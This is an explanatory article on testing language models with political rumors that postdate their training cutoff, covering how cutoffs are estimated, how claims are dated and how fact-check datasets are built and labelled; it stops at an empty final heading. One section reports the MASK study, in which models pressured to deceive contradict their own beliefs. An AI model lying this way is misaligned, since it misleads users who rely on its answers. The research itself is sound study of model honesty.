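# Testing Language Models on Political Rumors Newer Than Their Training Data

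## Training cutoffs, fact-checked claims and the reason to test on new rumors

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a fixed collection of web pages, books and other documents. Developers release a model some months after its collection closes, so it lacks later events and the rumors about them. People still ask chatbots whether a political story they have just seen is true. To test how good the answers are, researchers can use the archives of professional fact-checkers, which hold tens of thousands of claims with a ruling on each. But those archives are on the open web, where developers collect training text, so the rulings may be in a model's training data. Researchers therefore also test on political rumors that first appeared after that data ended.

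The *training cutoff* is the date after which a developer says a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Its page for *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. One likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. This makes it harder to establish that a rumor is newer than a model's training data.

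A model's *stored knowledge* is what it can produce from training alone. Papers often call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the prediction. The trained model contains no searchable copy of the text. To answer a question, it computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. It can reproduce a statement almost word for word if the statement appeared in thousands of documents, but may not reproduce one that appeared in only two. In a *closed-book test*, the model can use only its stored knowledge, while in a *search-enabled test* it may also search the web before answering.

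### How verdicts get into training data

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates statements on a six-step scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. Snopes, an older American site, and the fact-checking desk of the French news agency AFP work in much the same way. Each publishes articles that quote a claim, lay out the evidence and give a *verdict*, which researchers use as the correct answer when they score a model. Fact-checkers seldom contradict one another. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found one conflicting verdict among the 749 claims that both had covered, after adjusting for small differences in rating. This agreement is reassuring about clear cases, but it does not prove that the verdicts are right.

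Fact-checks are published on the web, so unless the publisher blocks web crawlers, they can end up in Common Crawl, a free archive run by a small nonprofit. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes of pages going back to 2008, and Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes it as one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI. Rumors get in too. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found state-adjacent propaganda there. Training data therefore probably includes many repetitions of a well-known political falsehood, along with its refutation.

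On November 6, 2020, three days after the US presidential election, PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's claim about illegal votes Pants on Fire. *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) tested ChatGPT on claims from PolitiFact's archive, and ChatGPT thoroughly refuted several claims of mass fraud in that election. The training data for that version ran to September 2021, so it covered ten months of court rulings, recounts and fact-checks. The model may have reproduced a published verdict, put the answer together from the court rulings, or only learned that claims worded like this one usually turn out false. The answer "false" would look the same in each case, but only the ability to put an answer together from evidence would be much help with a new rumor.

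*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) raised the objection that a model may remember published verdicts, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, on 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022. The sample had 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, and the models saw only the statement, its author and its date. With the ratings grouped into a false half and a true half, both models were right on about 92% of the Pants on Fire claims, which could reflect skill or memory. But part of GPT-3.5's success on falsehoods came from a lean towards "false", since it called 58.2% of all the claims false and was right only 36% to 49% of the time on claims from the true half. GPT-4 gave the exact rating "Pants on Fire" to just 29% of the claims that carried it, well below what verbatim recall of PolitiFact's verdicts should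 produce. Most of the 3,000 claims were never famous, however, and recall may well be stronger for the few that were.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of recall in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, write a fact-checking article on each claim from memory. GPT-4o-Mini, one of the six, also extracted the pieces of evidence from each model's article and from the human fact-checker's. An algorithm matched the two lists one to one to maximize total similarity, and the score was that total divided by the number of pieces in the human article. A model therefore scored lower if it left out evidence the human had used, and padding its article did not raise its score.

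He and colleagues ran this on 491 older claims, none later than October 2020, and on 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. On two measures that compare meaning instead of wording, the models averaged 62% to 67% on the old claims and 53% to 60% on the new ones. The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because two passages about the same senator will resemble each other even if their claims differ. The gap between old and new claims is more informative. All six models scored higher on the old claims, by 6 to 11 points, as one would expect if they had absorbed much of the evidence on those claims. Other differences between the two sets may explain some of the gap.

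### Held-out items and post-cutoff rumors

Machine learning researchers usually guard against memorized answers by testing a model on *held-out items*, questions they keep out of its training data. Someone who trains a small model on their own data can set aside a fifth of it before training. Outside researchers cannot do this with a commercial language model because they do not choose its training text and usually cannot inspect it.

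Researchers can use dates to choose rumors whose fact-checks a model could not have seen in training, because a document from 2024 cannot contain a ruling on a rumor that started in 2026. A *post-cutoff rumor* is a claim that first circulated after the tested model's training cutoff, whether it proved true or false. Including true claims matters because early reports of real events can sound just as unlikely as inventions.

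On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and social media users posted images and videos presented as the aftermath. PolitiFact rated that material Pants on Fire two days later (Tuquero, 2026, *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*). One user had said he used AI to make an image of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro; the escorts in the authentic pictures wore no fatigues. A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has seen neither the true report nor the debunking of the false pictures. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is the end of April 2026, after both were published, so PolitiFact's verdict may be in its training data. The same claim can therefore test how an older model handles unseen news but only test what a newer model remembers.

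A closed-book test on a post-cutoff rumor shows what a model does when it cannot recall the answer. It may reason from background knowledge, such as who holds which office and what the law permits, fall back on a tendency to answer "false", or say that it cannot tell. A search-enabled test measures whether the model can find and weigh recent evidence, which is closer to what a user needs.

### What PolitiFact's 2023 test mixed together

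The training cutoff became visible to fact-checkers in the spring of 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Abels, a reporter at PolitiFact, picked 40 of the site's fact-checks across a range of subjects and ratings and asked the free version of ChatGPT two questions about each. In half of the 40 tests, ChatGPT made a mistake, declined to answer or reached a different conclusion from PolitiFact. Nearly every answer included a notice that its knowledge ended in September 2021. Sometimes it gave the cutoff as its reason for not rating a claim even though the event had happened before that date.

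Many of ChatGPT's problems were unrelated to its training cutoff. It sometimes gave two different ratings when Abels asked the same question twice. On a claim about oil reserves, it had the right data but got the arithmetic wrong. Before the cutoff, PolitiFact had rated two invented quotations False, one attributed to Kamala Harris and the other to Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. ChatGPT called the Harris quotation "categorically" false but declined to rate the Greene one. Abels did not count how many failures came from the cutoff, and one early chatbot's score on 40 claims is not evidence of how current models perform. The test is still useful because its claims include three kinds that people often confuse.

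The 2020 fraud claims are *famous debunked claims*. Thousands of pages discuss them, verdict included, and ChatGPT handled them well.

The ban on whole milk in schools is an *obscure claim from before the cutoff*. The rule was about ten years old, and on June 7, 2021, three months before ChatGPT's training data ended, PolitiFact confirmed that New York schools could not offer whole milk. But ChatGPT showed no knowledge of the rule. A verdict published before the cutoff may be missing from the training data, or the model may not have retained it.

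One *post-cutoff claim* was a rumor about the RESTRICT Act, a 2023 US bill. According to the rumor, the bill would make it a crime to use a VPN, a service that hides an internet user's location. PolitiFact published its check on April 19, 2023. ChatGPT rated a claim about the bill incorrectly because it had no information that the bill existed. In another case, it confused a new bill of Florida governor Ron DeSantis with an old one, which is arguably worse because an answer about the wrong bill can look well informed.

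The errors about milk and the RESTRICT Act count the same in a score, but they call for different responses. The information about milk was public before the cutoff, so a model with better recall might have produced it. The bill came after the cutoff, so better recall would not have helped. Mixing the two kinds of error also distorts comparisons. If a researcher compares famous old hoaxes with this month's rumors, accuracy will drop, and some of the drop will come from the new rumors being obscure rather than new. It is fairer to compare new rumors with old claims that drew about as much attention. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims and, where it could, separated those from before and after the cutoff, but even in a study that large, splitting claims by date alone does not control for how much attention they drew.

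The date of a verdict doesn't reliably show whether a model could judge the claim from its training data. PolitiFact published its check on whether the sun prevents skin cancer on May 11, 2023, long after ChatGPT's cutoff. ChatGPT still answered correctly that it does not, because medical knowledge from before 2021 was enough to settle the question.

### Being wrong without lying

Scoring a model's answers against verdicts measures *truthfulness*, which people easily confuse with *honesty*. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if it states S only when S is true, and honest if it states S only when it believes S. Testing for honesty therefore means comparing a model's statements with its beliefs rather than with the world. A model that believes a false rumor and repeats it is honest but untruthful. A model that believes a rumor, but calls it false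 because the user seems to want that answer, may be giving the correct answer dishonestly.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so a test of honesty needs a working definition of belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to deceive. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, and count a lie if its statement contradicts its earlier answer. If the neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge, they record "no belief" and the model's statement cannot count as a lie.

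Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Better scores on a rumor test therefore don't show that models have become more honest. Ren and colleagues also set their questions, where possible, in years that the training data covers, since a model might reasonably assume the world has changed by a later date, whereas a test on post-cutoff rumors deliberately uses those later dates.

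A model with no information about a rumor can thus be wrong without lying. Hours after Maduro's capture, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and a version with a training cutoff of September 2024 replied, "That didn't happen." According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on January 5, after searching the web. The first answer was false, but Maduro was still in office in all of the model's training data, and there is no sign that the model believed he had been captured.

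ChatGPT's denial can still be faulted. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They would not penalise a system for a falsehood if all the information available to it indicated that the statement was true. The denial does badly by this standard because ChatGPT had access to a search tool. A model in a closed-book test has no such tool, but it can still say that the event may be later than its training data, as the ChatGPT of 2023 did almost every time, and a flat "that didn't happen" omits this caveat.

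## Establishing that a rumor is newer than the model

A rumor is new only relative to a particular model. To call it post-cutoff, researchers need to know when the model's knowledge ends and when the rumor began to circulate. Developers publish a cutoff date for many models, and fact-check databases give some date for nearly every entry, but comparing the two is unreliable because either date can be off by months or even years.

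### Stated and effective cutoffs

The *stated cutoff* is the training cutoff date that a model's developer publishes. The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which the model shows knowledge of events. Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the second term in *Dated Data* (2024) and pointed out that one model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

The developers of RedPajama, a model with openly published training data, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet Cheng and colleagues found that the model best matched Wikipedia articles as they stood in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the training data came from versions older than 2023, because new releases of Common Crawl contain many old pages and the software used to remove duplicates missed many copies, including some that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

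Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff has a similar effect. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that accuracy on dated facts fell as the cutoff approached, and attributed this to the small amount of text about recent events in the training data. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that every model it tested declined faster from around September 2021, and suggested that common training collections may contain too much text from before then. Both studies tested models that are now old, but the same lag in coverage should affect newer ones.

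Later training can make a model's effective cutoff later than its stated one. After *pretraining*, the long first phase, developers usually continue with *fine-tuning*, a shorter phase on smaller collections such as example conversations. These collections can contain facts from after the pretraining data was gathered, so if the stated cutoff describes only the pretraining data, the model may have learned about later events.

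Some developers don't publish a training cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) listed 35 models in *LLMLagBench* and found no stated cutoff for 12 of them, including models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon. For AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, they found two stated cutoffs, five months apart. *TiEBe* (2025), a set of questions about dated world events, lists several models whose developers gave only the year 2023, which leaves twelve months of uncertainty.

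### How researchers estimate the effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues used *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N fragments it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave fragment i after seeing the ones before it. A model that gave every fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better prediction. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They averaged the perplexity for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. For three models whose training data contained a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, repeated three times, the lowest point fell in March 2020, so the method finds the right month at least when one version dominates the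 training data.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tense instead to estimate when a model's training data ends, in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave a model openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb (was, were) with that of a present or future one (is, are, will). They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as their estimate. Across 13 models that had not been fine-tuned, the estimate missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity. The comparison is a little unfair, since the perplexity method looks for the version of Wikipedia that a model learned best, which need not be the latest. The tense estimate also reflects later training. In OLMo2-1B, a small open model, it moved from 2021 to 2023 after a second, smaller stage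 of pretraining.

Neither method can show that a rumor from October is newer than a model with an August cutoff. Both also need the probabilities that the model computes, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

Dated questions can be used to test any model that gives answers. Pęzik and colleagues started from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven a week. They threw out questions that anyone could answer in advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They kept one about who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The language model that had drafted the questions scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. An algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for abrupt changes in the average. It applies a fixed penalty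 for each change, so it adds one only where the fit improves by more than the penalty.

The algorithm found two breaks in Claude Sonnet 4's scores, which averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second break is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model's knowledge was already patchier for events in the almost two years before it. Refusals can cause part of such a drop, because fine-tuning may train a model to decline questions about events after its declared cutoff even if pretraining covered them. Pęzik and colleagues therefore counted refusals separately, and found that Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 28.7% in the first period to 95.1% in the last.

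A falling score could also mean that the later questions are harder. *FinCutBench* (2026), which has 200 finance questions for each of 45 months, checked this by testing versions of Qwen2.5 on the same questions. Qwen2.5 was released before the period under study and could not have learned about any of those months, so a fall in its accuracy would suggest that the questions had become harder. Between the first four months and the last four, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 3.9 points and GPT-6-Astra's by 50.2. Nearly all of Astra's drop therefore reflects the end of its knowledge of finance, though its knowledge of political rumors may end in a different month.

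The table shows six of the models from Pęzik and colleagues' list.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breaks in its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
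| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | October 2023 | July 2024 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff doesn't work. GPT-4o mini's answer is two years too early, and gpt-oss-120b's is almost three. Models probably learn these answers during fine-tuning. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on data in which they had moved every year forward by 200, and the model then gave the current year as 2223. Before fine-tuning, it had given no consistent answer. The source of gpt-oss-120b's answer, September 2021, may be text copied from old chatbots, since ChatGPT often gave that cutoff in 2023.

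An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one does little harm to a test on new rumors, since the rumors are still new to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo is more worrying because its scores dropped at the stated cutoff and again seven months later, which suggests that it had some knowledge of the months in between. Pęzik and colleagues think that multiple breaks in a model's scores may correspond to different phases of training. A researcher who relied on the stated date would have treated a rumor from early 2022 as new to GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps wrongly.

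### The four dates of a claim

A researcher can date a fact-checked claim by when the event happened, when the rumor about it first appeared, when a fact-checker published a verdict, or whatever date the database gives. For the false pictures of Maduro's capture, the event, the first posts and PolitiFact's verdict all fell within a few days in January 2026, so it hardly matters which date the researcher uses. But fact-checkers also check claims that have circulated for years, and people start new rumors about old events.

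A rumor is newer than the model if it first appeared after the training cutoff, but the date it first appeared is usually the hardest to find. The first post may be gone, or may have been in a private group. The date of a fact-check is easy to find, but it shows only that the rumor existed by then. If researchers keep every claim checked after the cutoff, they keep the new rumors along with an unknown number of old ones. They can instead filter by the date of the event, since a rumor about an unforeseen event can hardly be older than the event, but this excludes new rumors about old events, such as a fresh story about the 2020 election.

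The dates in a database can be a mix of when claims were fact-checked and when they were made. Many researchers use ClaimReview, a format in which fact-checkers tag their articles so that search engines can read the claim and the verdict. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, collected more than 250,000 claims from it. They dated each claim by its fact-check or, if that date was missing, by the date of the claim. Two claims with the same date in such a collection may therefore have started circulating at quite different times.

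A fact-check published after a model's training cutoff can cover claims about events from before it. Guo and colleagues wanted claims about events after October 2023, the stated cutoff of GPT-4o mini, and drew their events from fact-checks dated November 2023 or later. One was Project 2025, a plan for a conservative US administration that became a campaign issue in 2024. But one of the true claims in their test is that Paul Dans was the project's original director from its founding in 2022, at least nine months before the cutoff. Another claim about the project concerns a handbook that the Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind it, first published in January 1981.

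A model can sometimes answer questions about news events after its cutoff using older information. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) took 1,802 questions from TiEBe about events between November 2024 and April 2026. One is tied to an April 2026 event but asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a stated cutoff of June 2024, answered it correctly. It also gave the correct October 2025 date for the end of Windows 10 support, which Microsoft had announced years in advance.

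In a forecasting test, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) dealt with the related problem of late reporting. The questions came from news articles published between May and August 2025, but some concerned matters that had been settled before May. The researchers used a model with web search to find when each matter was settled, then removed those questions. Researchers could run a similar search for the earliest trace of a rumor, though it would miss deleted posts and could get dates wrong.

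### The safety margin

Since both dates are uncertain, careful researchers leave a gap between the model's cutoff and the earliest claim in the test. For GPT-5.2, He and colleagues left September as a gap between OpenAI's stated cutoff of August 2025 and their first new claims in October. The same claims came almost two years after GPT-4o mini's cutoff. The researchers listed the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 as unknown, so the gap for those models cannot be calculated. If a model can be downloaded, its release date is a firm upper limit on its cutoff, because the downloaded copy cannot have learned anything later. A test of such a model can safely start after its release. The release date is less reliable for models that run only on the developer's servers, because the developer can change them.

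Lai and Huang left no gap between the end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data and the start of their new questions. Anthropic's documentation lists October 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, but Anthropic also says there that the training data runs through November 2024, the month in which the new questions begin. The overlap probably had little effect, since the model answered only 1.8% of the new questions correctly when it had no documents to read.

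The right margin depends on which error it has to cover. A month or two is enough for a vague cutoff and the usual delay between a rumor and its fact-check. It would not have covered the seven extra months in GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, and no practical margin covers a claim about 2022 that fact-checkers didn't reach until 2024. A longer margin also makes researchers wait longer for enough new claims to accumulate.

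Studies that compare new claims with old ones also need a gap between the old claims and the training cutoff, because models perform poorly on events from the last months before it. Lai and Huang's older questions stop in April 2024, two months before the earliest stated cutoff among their models. Even with that gap, DeepSeek-V3 answered only 749 of 1,825 older questions correctly without documents.

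### Asking the model what it knows

Guo and colleagues wanted to test whether a briefing on common persuasion tactics helps a model judge claims it knows little about, so they had to establish what GPT-4o mini knew. They did this in two stages and did not rely on dates alone.

In the first stage, Guo and colleagues asked the model about events from 20 topics dating from after October 2023. They asked what year each event took place, whether the model had reliable knowledge of it, which specific facts it could recall, and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. They dropped 12 topics, including climate change and COVID-19, for which the model reported reliable knowledge with a confidence of 4. They kept the other eight, for which it placed the event after its cutoff, gave no facts and rated its confidence at 1. These included the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore,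 the 2024 Paris Olympics and Project 2025.

The second stage concerned single claims. GPT-4o, a larger model, had written 100 false claims about each of the eight events. For each of the 800, GPT-4o mini had to answer true, false or uncertain, and then choose the basis of its answer from four options:

| Basis | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| No basis | no reliable grounds for a judgement | 398 |
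| General knowledge | background knowledge is enough to refute the claim | 370 |
| Pattern recognition | the claim resembles a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Factual recall | specific facts from training | 1 |

So even for events that the model had reported knowing nothing about, it reported enough background to refute nearly half of the claims. For example, rejecting a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips does not require knowing what happened at its 2024 meeting. Only 17% of the claims about that meeting were classified as "no basis", compared with 55% to 63% for the Olympics, the bridge, Project 2025 and Iran's missile attack on Israel. An event-level check alone would have treated all 800 claims as equally new.

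The labels correspond to a difference in how the model rates claims. Guo and colleagues took 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones about the same events, and had the model rate how believable each was from 1 to 7. Without a briefing, it rated the true claims 0.28 points above the "no basis" false claims and 1.27 points above the "general knowledge" ones. Because both comparisons used the same true claims, the smaller gap shows that the model was worse at rejecting the claims for which it had reported no basis. This is useful evidence, but the labels and the ratings come from the same model.

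The main weakness, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that both stages rely on the model's self-reports, and neither checks its training data. When Pęzik and colleagues asked the same model for its cutoff, its answer was two years too early. The model's self-reports indicated no reliable knowledge of the Paris Olympics, although the International Olympic Committee had awarded the 2024 Games to Paris in 2017. Some topics, such as "Global Election Fraud Allegations", are not events with a single year. The second stage covered only the false claims, so it could not catch the true claims about Project 2025 that predated the cutoff.

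The "no basis" label can't establish that an event is newer than a model's training data. In a repeat of the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose January 2025 cutoff falls after most of the events, still reported no basis for 105 of the 240 false claims, compared with 108 for GPT-4o mini. Guo and colleagues explain that the false claims came from an AI model and never circulated, so a model can lack grounds for judging them even if it knows the event. The two models might have differed more on real rumors, which people spread and fact-checkers wrote about.

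Lai and Huang tested what a model knew by asking it each question without any documents, rather than relying on self-reports. They counted an item as known only if the model's answer matched the correct one. The six models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of the new questions correctly. Because they asked each question only once, a lucky guess or a slip could misclassify an item. Guessing would be a much bigger problem with rumors, since a model that knows nothing can still be right half the time if it only has to answer true or false. To use this check, researchers would have to turn each rumor into an open question, such as what a bill bans or who signed it.

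## Collecting new political rumors and labelling them true or false

Once researchers have chosen safe dates, they need rumors from those dates with a verdict on each. Most take both from professional fact-checkers, but fact-checkers write for human readers, so turning their articles into test items takes several steps. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) automated all of these steps in *VeriTaS*. They released their test set in January 2026 and have since extended it to 25,000 claims in 54 languages from 104 fact-checking organisations, with 1,000 claims for each quarter from early 2020 to March 2026. They have promised to add to it every quarter until at least the end of 2028.

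One rumor from the 2026 US midterm elections involved a video of a ballot return envelope from Ventura County, California, with a hole punched in one side. A man explained that if voters inserted the ballot a certain way, the bubble for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor, would show through the hole. A popular post on X presented the video as proof that California was rigging elections. The video is about the November 2026 ballot, so the rumor is newer than the stated cutoffs of both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

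### Finding fact-checks and the posts behind them

Researchers usually start with ClaimReview, the code fact-checkers use to tag their articles. Rothermel and colleagues gathered about 398,000 ClaimReview records from Google's fact-check database, the fact-checkers' own sites, and an open archive called Data Commons. They removed about 1,200 records that dated the claim later than the article checking it.

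Google used the tags to highlight fact-checks in its search results until 2025, when it retired the feature, which annoyed the fact-checkers whom Poynter (2025) interviewed. Google (2025) later also removed the format from Search Console, its tool for website owners. According to a press report in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, Google is keeping Fact Check Explorer, a search engine for fact-checks, but publishers now have less reason to add the tags. The supply of tagged fact-checks was already shrinking: a week after Google's announcement, Ryan (2025) reported in *2025 census* that there were about 6% fewer than in 2024.

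The table shows how Rothermel and colleagues got from these records to test items.

| Stage | What the software does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects ClaimReview records | 398,000 records |
| 2 | Keeps accredited publishers | 335,000 records |
| 3 | Downloads the full fact-checks | 208,000 articles |
| 4 | Finds the posts in which the claims appeared | 94,000 claims with posts |
| 5 | Rewrites the claims | 72,000 claims |
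| 6 | Converts the verdicts to one scale | 36,000 labelled claims |
| 7 | Writes corrected, true versions of false claims | 17,000 corrected claims |

The researchers left some material unprocessed once they had enough claims, so the falling numbers overstate how much the software rejected.

Anyone can add ClaimReview code to a web page, so the second stage keeps only records published by members of the International Fact-Checking Network or its European counterpart. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), its members must disclose their methods, funding and corrections policy, and document each check so that others can replicate it. Membership doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, but it lets a researcher trace how the fact-checker reached one. The filter removed 16% of the records.

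The search for original posts removed far more claims. Only 13.3% of ClaimReview records link to the place where the claim appeared, so GPT-5 mini looked in the text of the fact-checks for links, including those to archived copies. Rothermel and colleagues still dropped 105,000 claims, over half of those they processed at this stage. The envelope rumor would probably survive, since it has a video and a widely shared post. A remark from a campaign speech might not, because there may be no post to find, and the software skips videos longer than five minutes. The researchers also favoured claims with images or videos when they chose the final 25,000, capping these at 80%. As a result, the set leans towards social media hoaxes rather than politicians' spoken remarks.

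Fact-checkers often cover the same rumor in different words. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), from October 26, checked whether a punch hole in a California ballot envelope proved election rigging. The Associated Press (AP) checked the same video in a round-up, *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (Salina Post, 2026), and named Ventura County in its wording of the claim. If both entries stay in a test, a model that gets the rumor wrong is marked wrong twice. He et al. removed such repeats from their set of claims from late 2025.

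Rothermel and colleagues did not systematically remove duplicates, but they used a language model to compare the meaning of every pair of claims. They found 112 pairs that made mostly the same assertion, so duplicates affect at most about 0.45% of the set. They acknowledge that translations remain a problem, because AFP, which supplied a quarter of the claims, publishes some fact-checks in several languages.

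Election rumors make this comparison harder. Brouard and Harper (2026) point out in *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* that election misinformation often follows the same pattern every cycle. Software that compares only meaning may treat a 2026 story about ballots in a truck as a copy of a 2024 one, even though the stories concern different trucks and need separate checks.

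### Wording the claim

The claim text in a ClaimReview record is often unusable as it stands. It may be half a sentence, start with "Social media posts claiming", or give away the verdict by mentioning "a fake video". Headlines are no better. For example, Lead Stories put "Does NOT Prove Election Rigging" in the headline of its envelope check, so a model given that headline could simply repeat the verdict.

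Rothermel et al. had language models rewrite every claim as a short statement that makes sense by itself. GPT-5.2 rewrote claims without video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote most of those with video. The models saw the fact-check, the original post, the name of the person who made the claim and the date, and they kept the claim in its original language. Two smaller models then checked the results and rejected 480 that revealed the verdict, lacked a necessary image or exceeded 70 words. In *M4FC* (2025), a set of fact-checked claims about images, GPT-4o removed words that revealed the verdict. He et al. had a model discard badly worded claims instead of rewriting them. This preserves the human wording but loses rumors that a small edit could have made usable.

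Rewriting can also change the correct answer. The envelope rumor contains at least two claims. One is that officials placed the hole to see how people voted. The county's spokesperson denied this, telling AP that the holes guide voters with impaired vision to the signature line and that one of them also lets workers check that the envelope is empty. The other claim is that a voter's choice can show through the hole. California's secretary of state told worried voters that they could insert the ballot so that their choices were hidden, which suggests that this can happen. A rewrite that kept only the second claim could be true and still carry the label "false". A good rewrite keeps the accusation that the fact-checker ruled on, such as "Ventura County punched holes in its 2026 ballot envelopes so that officials could see votes for governor."

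### Putting unlike ratings on one scale

Fact-checkers don't share a rating system. PolitiFact uses six steps, the Washington Post gave out Pinocchios, and others write "legend" or "no evidence". The simplest way to combine their ratings is a fixed table that assigns each one to a category. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* used five categories, from False to True, and added new ratings to an existing table by hand. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) also used fixed rules for its French and German claims, and for the German ones it could use assignments that people had already verified. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reduced all ratings to true or false.

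A fixed table gives the same rating the same label whatever the article says, which is a problem for political claims that are partly right. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of PolitiFact's newsletter, describes a Florida attack ad that said Republican senator Ashley Moody "cast the deciding vote" to block the release of the Epstein files. Moody did vote with nearly all her Republican colleagues to set aside an amendment that could have released the files. But her vote was not decisive, because Vice President JD Vance could have broken a tie. PolitiFact rated the ad Mostly False, so a true-or-false test gives this partly accurate ad the same label as an invented quotation.

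Rumors are also hard to label when a fact-check relies on a lack of evidence. Lead Stories checked photos that supposedly showed a pickup truck carrying ballots through Menifee, California, and answered "No, that's not true", based on a Postal Service statement that began "There is no evidence". A strict reader might label the claim "unproven" instead of "false", and that choice would determine whether a model that answered "unproven" was marked correct.

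Rothermel and colleagues had four models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, read each fact-check and score the claim on up to four properties:

- *Authenticity*: whether the image or video is a genuine recording.
- *Contextualization*: whether it shows what the claim says it shows.
- *Veracity*: whether the text of the claim is true.
- *Context coverage*: whether the claim avoids misleading people by leaving something out.

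Each score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for complete uncertainty, and the software averages the four models' scores. The overall label, called integrity, is the lowest of the last three averages:

integrity = min(contextualization, veracity, context coverage)

A claim counts as sound if its score is above 1/3 and as compromised if its score is below −1/3. The formula leaves out authenticity because a claim about fake material can be accurate. A post that said "this picture of Maduro's capture is AI-generated" could be sound even though the picture is not authentic.

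The envelope video seems to show a Ventura County envelope, so it would probably pass contextualization. If three models then scored veracity at −1 and the fourth at −2/3, the average would be about −0.92. The software would stop there and label the claim compromised.

The method can represent uncertainty, but the finished set has few claims for which "unclear" is the correct answer. Only 94 of the 25,000 claims have an integrity score in the uncertain middle range, partly because fact-checkers publish when they have reached a conclusion. The researchers also dropped 318 claims on which the four models' scores differed by more than one point.

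### Checking the labels by hand

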